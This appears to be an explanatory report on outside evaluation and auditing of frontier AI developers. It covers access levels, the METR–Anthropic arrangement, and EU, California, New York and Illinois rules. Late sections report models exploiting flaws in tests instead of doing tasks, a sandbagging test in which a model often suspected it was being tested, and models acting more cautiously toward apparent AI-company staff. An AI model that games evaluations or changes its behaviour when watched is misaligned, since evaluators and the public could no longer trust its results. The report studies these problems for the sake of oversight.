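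DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. They therefore could not always tell whether something was missing from DeepMind's safety work or only from its paper. For example, the company may have a full hazard analysis that it did not publish. The reviewers also could not find out whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or it was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

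They also spent time reconstructing things that DeepMind could perhaps have sent them in an afternoon. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing analysis and then continued. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests. Vague assurances give reviewers much less to criticise, and the reviewers acknowledge that criticism could discourage other companies from being as open as DeepMind.

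### What each level of access allows

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three things a company can grant separately: use of the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels (AL), which they think correspond to different readings of the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice calls for.

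| Level | Use of the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send it questions and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

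At AL1 (black-box access), an evaluator who gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus has shown that the model can explain it. An evaluator who fails learns much less, because the model may not know, it may have refused, or the evaluator may have asked badly. It helps if the company also shows the model's reasoning or supplies a version that does not refuse, as it sometimes does at this level.

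With AL2, evaluators can target their tests more easily. They can use the probabilities of possible next words to see whether the model almost gave the right answer and to make results less dependent on chance. If they can also read the company's internal results and descriptions of its safeguards, they can look for what the company's own tests missed and check some of its claims.

At AL3, a reviewer can train the model further on a dangerous task to see whether an ability emerges that ordinary questions did not reveal. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than failure on ordinary questions alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have some dangerous ability, that black-box tests detect it in 40% of those models and white-box tests in 80%, and that neither kind of test gives false positives. A model then has a 6.3% chance of having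 the ability if black-box tests find nothing, and a 2.2% chance if white-box tests find nothing.

Even full access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones for a model that behaves unexpectedly.

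Access arrangements don't always fit one level. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the models' output and raw reasoning, which counts as black-box access, but it also had a great deal of non-public information. It needed that information more than access to the models' internal workings, because it was partly assessing how well companies monitor their agents. By contrast, evaluators of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can examine every internal number but may learn little about the training data or the developer's own tests. The three evaluations that METR lists as having no company involvement are all of open-weight Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

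### Why companies rely on their own teams

Companies have reasons besides avoiding criticism to keep risk assessment in-house. Someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them. Even a model's next-word probabilities can reveal its size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but accept they could be serious.

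The evaluators' own security matters too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its public computer systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

Outside reviews also take time. Company staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the reviewers, and a long evaluation may delay a release. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, with no reply from the company and no second review. An internal team can start sooner, and it already knows how the model works and where the records are.

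Many of these problems have ordinary solutions. Charnock and colleagues point to industries where auditors use temporary accounts, read sensitive documents on site, and deal with a single liaison officer. A company can also let evaluators run certain analyses of a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the model.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members, that Anthropic gave them computers and a place to work, and that Anthropic has no veto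 over publication of their risk analysis.

Five days after the change, METR published a review under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's internal report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

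Anthropic says independent evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. But METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation, and six people who spend months working at Anthropic may come to share the company's assumptions. It would help if someone who has not worked there checked their draft.

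### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A finding improves safety only if somebody acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that people had acted on evaluation findings. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

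The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers also found that governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and that only one case involved binding action.

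These figures are a lower limit on how often companies responded. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, especially if the announcement would show attackers where to look, or may not credit the evaluator because it was already working on the problem. It may also have had good reason to think a finding was mistaken, and a published rebuttal would not have counted as a fix. Casper had already argued for stronger outside evaluation as a co-author of the proposal for access levels, but the counting rules are strict enough for a critic to check individual cases.

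Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 significant findings, 77 would remain without an adequate response, and the public can't tell which ones. It would be easier to tell if companies published their replies, as the NRC's staff do when they reply to its advisory committee. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. An AI company that needs to keep the details of a fix secret could still let the evaluator retest the model and publish whether the weakness was gone.

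## What laws and company policies require of AI risk reviews

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic let it. As of December 2026, a European code of practice and laws in three American states deal with outside review of frontier AI developers. Some require a company to obtain a review, but others only require it to disclose any reviews it has had. Under a disclosure rule, a company that has had no outside review can say so and still comply.

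| Law or code | Must the company disclose outside reviews? | Must it obtain one? | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, with two exceptions | 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | No | 1 January 2027 |

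### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to have an audit. In California, large developers must also describe any third-party evaluations when they release a model, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Another law firm's briefing, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026),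 confirms that neither state requires independent audits.

A disclosure can still become binding. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it risks a fine of up to $1 million. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise very little.

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with companies designing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims. That is reasonable for a new industry, but a company that has never had a thorough review has little such evidence to disclose. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California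 will need a stronger system of outside evaluation.

### Europe's requirement and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

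Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, it must have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The company chooses the evaluators, but they need expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. It must give them adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. It must also provide information, computing power and engineering support, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas two evaluators had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access. A company could therefore argue that an evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals.

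A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. This sensibly spares a company from repeating the whole process for a smaller, weaker version of an existing model. But the company makes the comparison itself and may disregard minor gains in ability. Suppose it treats a 2% rise in a benchmark score as minor and compares each release with the one before. After ten such increases, the score would be 22% higher, and the company would not have needed outside evaluators for any of those releases. The wording leaves room for this, though a careful company would notice the total increase.

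The other exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code has separate rules for evaluators who study a model after release. Companies must give enough of these evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Companies can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

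Under the code, an adverse finding doesn't automatically stop a release. Signatories may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but they write the acceptance criteria and decide whether the model meets them. They must explain to the EU's AI Office how the evaluators' findings affected the decision and what conditions would invalidate their case for going ahead. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

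### The yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, an outside auditor must report annually on each developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law. The auditor must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. These rules guard against open bribery, but the law contains nothing like the random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements that made pollution audits in Gujarat more accurate.

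Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the material on its premises. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. According to Latham & Watkins, the state also gets a redacted copy. A bill in the New York State Senate would go further by letting the attorney general inspect an unredacted report and having the reviewer, not the company, publish the summary. Having the reviewer publish it would be an improvement, since the summary is the part most people read, as it was with the Reactor Safety Study.

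The audit's biggest weakness is that the auditor reports on compliance with the law, so a company could follow a poor framework exactly and pass. Passing would then reveal little about whether the company's models were dangerous. Cooley expects the audits to involve more than this, including difficult judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. The audits' value will depend largely on whether the first auditors treat a weak safeguard as a failure to comply.

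A bad audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, though the attorney general can sue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit. The audit rule applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost far more. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in court, and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies. This is normal advice from a law firm, but companies that follow it may try to keep the most damaging findings out of the report.

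Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains that political institutions move slowly. The Illinois audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, and developers will probably have released several generations of models by then.

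Federal policy could also replace Illinois's rules. The state will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if it finds the two substantially equivalent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review would presumably not qualify because it is voluntary, but a later federal law might.

### California's optional auditors

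California took a different approach to audits on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reported. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces, explicitly does not require any developer to hire one, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary.

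These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the verdict. The agency must set procedures for suspending organizations that have conflicts of interest or whose conduct casts doubt on their competence. The other bill, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars them from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. According to CalMatters, an auditor who breaks the bill's rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

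A developer might volunteer for an audit to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. This could persuade a careful company to pay for a good audit, but a careless one might look for a lenient auditor. Suspending lenient auditors would help if someone checks enough of their work to identify them.

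### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's scaling policy is a set of rules the company wrote for itself to manage the risks of more capable models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, identifies periodic risk reports and a safety roadmap as the most important commitments. It concludes that the policy depends on trust in Anthropic because the company can change it at any time.

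On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to verify that they had done so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR's team started work on similar terms the next month.

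| | EU code | Illinois audit | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The code sets no fee; the company supplies computing and other resources | The company, regardless of the result | Evaluators may not depend on Anthropic financially; METR takes no payment |
| Access | Model, information and usually at least 20 business days | All material reasonably necessary | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams |
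| Publication | After release, the company can normally delay findings by at most 30 business days | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report | Evaluators publish, after redactions by Anthropic |
| Effect of an adverse finding | The company must take it into account | The attorney general can seek a fine | Evaluators can publish it |

OpenAI's promises cover how to test more than who should test. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning where they needed it to look for deception. The playbook does not cover who picks or pays the evaluators, who controls publication, or whether a bad result can delay a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provided for outside tests of dangerous capabilities if the company thought a release warranted them and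 testers were available. The company's leaders made the decision after hearing from an internal safety group.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was looser still, because it allowed for outside evaluators when the company needed their expertise but didn't promise to use any. Signing the EU code therefore commits a company to more outside testing of the most capable models than either framework did.

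### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and a large group of colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Outsiders with deep access to private information would verify companies' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

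Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how safe the company is. At Level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At Level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

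Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. An engineer at Level 1 might accept the factory's test record for the relief valve, while at Level 4 she would have to show that nobody had forged it. Readers could see from the labels how much an auditor had taken on trust, and that no current audit can rule out a determined effort to deceive.

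Many of the other ideas come from older industries. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to test their computer security by breaking in, and the authors think AI companies could do the same on controlled terms. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would wait for a time before moving between an auditor and a company it might audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

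Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it also repeated part of some audits, it would serve the same purpose for AI as the unannounced measurements did in Gujarat, at least for claims that someone can check.

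Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Audits would be "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with occasional deep reviews, extra ones after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring in between. This suits AI better than a purely annual audit, because a company can change a model soon after an audit ends.

The proposal calls on the industry to urgently explore ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, but it doesn't settle on one. Several of its authors work for organizations that assess or might assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. The proposal does warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

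### Capture, redaction and narrow scope

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois law could fail in the same way, but New York's experience is a reason to broaden audits rather than abandon them.

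Anthropic's plan to have evaluators work inside the company has drawn a different objection. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk will go to the staff drinks on Friday and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

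Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But auditors who get to know a company's staff well enough to learn what isn't in the files will probably come to like some of them, which could make the auditors less independent. A company could reduce this problem by rotating its auditors.

The critics are also suspicious of redactions. Some redactions are justified, because publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Chiodo therefore goes too far in saying that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game". Edwards makes the better point that commercial and political interests will influence what a company calls sensitive. Anthropic's promise not to remove a finding for being unfavourable doesn't fully address this concern,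 since the evidence for such a finding may also be commercially sensitive, as much of METR's evidence on research acceleration was. A regulator with the right to read the full text could judge whether the company had redacted too much.

### Unsettled methods

Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is no agreement yet on what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. Test results depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which letting a model process ten times as much text improved its hacking performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. An auditor with less money could have run smaller tests and honestly reported that the model was much weaker.

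Deciding what counts as success can matter just as much. METR measured how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, based on the time a person would need. The result was about 13 hours at first, but about six hours after METR excluded cases in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 information that a high score might block its release, and so a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models also adapt to the apparent identity of the user and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who works inside a company and appears to the model to be an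 employee may therefore see its most cautious behaviour.

Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both sampling and methods that can find new problems in advance. OpenAI recommends that every report state which claim a test was meant to support, what setup and budget it used, and how the testers looked for cheating and deliberate failure. Another expert could then see why two audits reached different answers, though this won't settle the disagreements.

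### Too few reviewers

Malackowski and Malackowski argue that Illinois requires audits by a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins also expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make it very hard to staff.

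The pool of qualified reviewers is small enough that people often move between independent work, AI companies and government. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. These moves are not improper, but a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

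A rough calculation suggests that some kinds of review are possible despite the shortage. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Repeating it once a year at 15 companies would take about 410 person-weeks, or roughly nine people working full-time, which even a small profession could manage. But the study covered only one question, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also need specialists in security, biology and corporate governance.

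Governments are competing for the same people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had hired leading researchers from AI companies by headhunting them, deciding quickly and paying well above normal government salaries. Funders could recruit independent evaluators in the same way. If they don't, more companies in Europe may be able to claim the exception for those that can't find a qualified evaluator.
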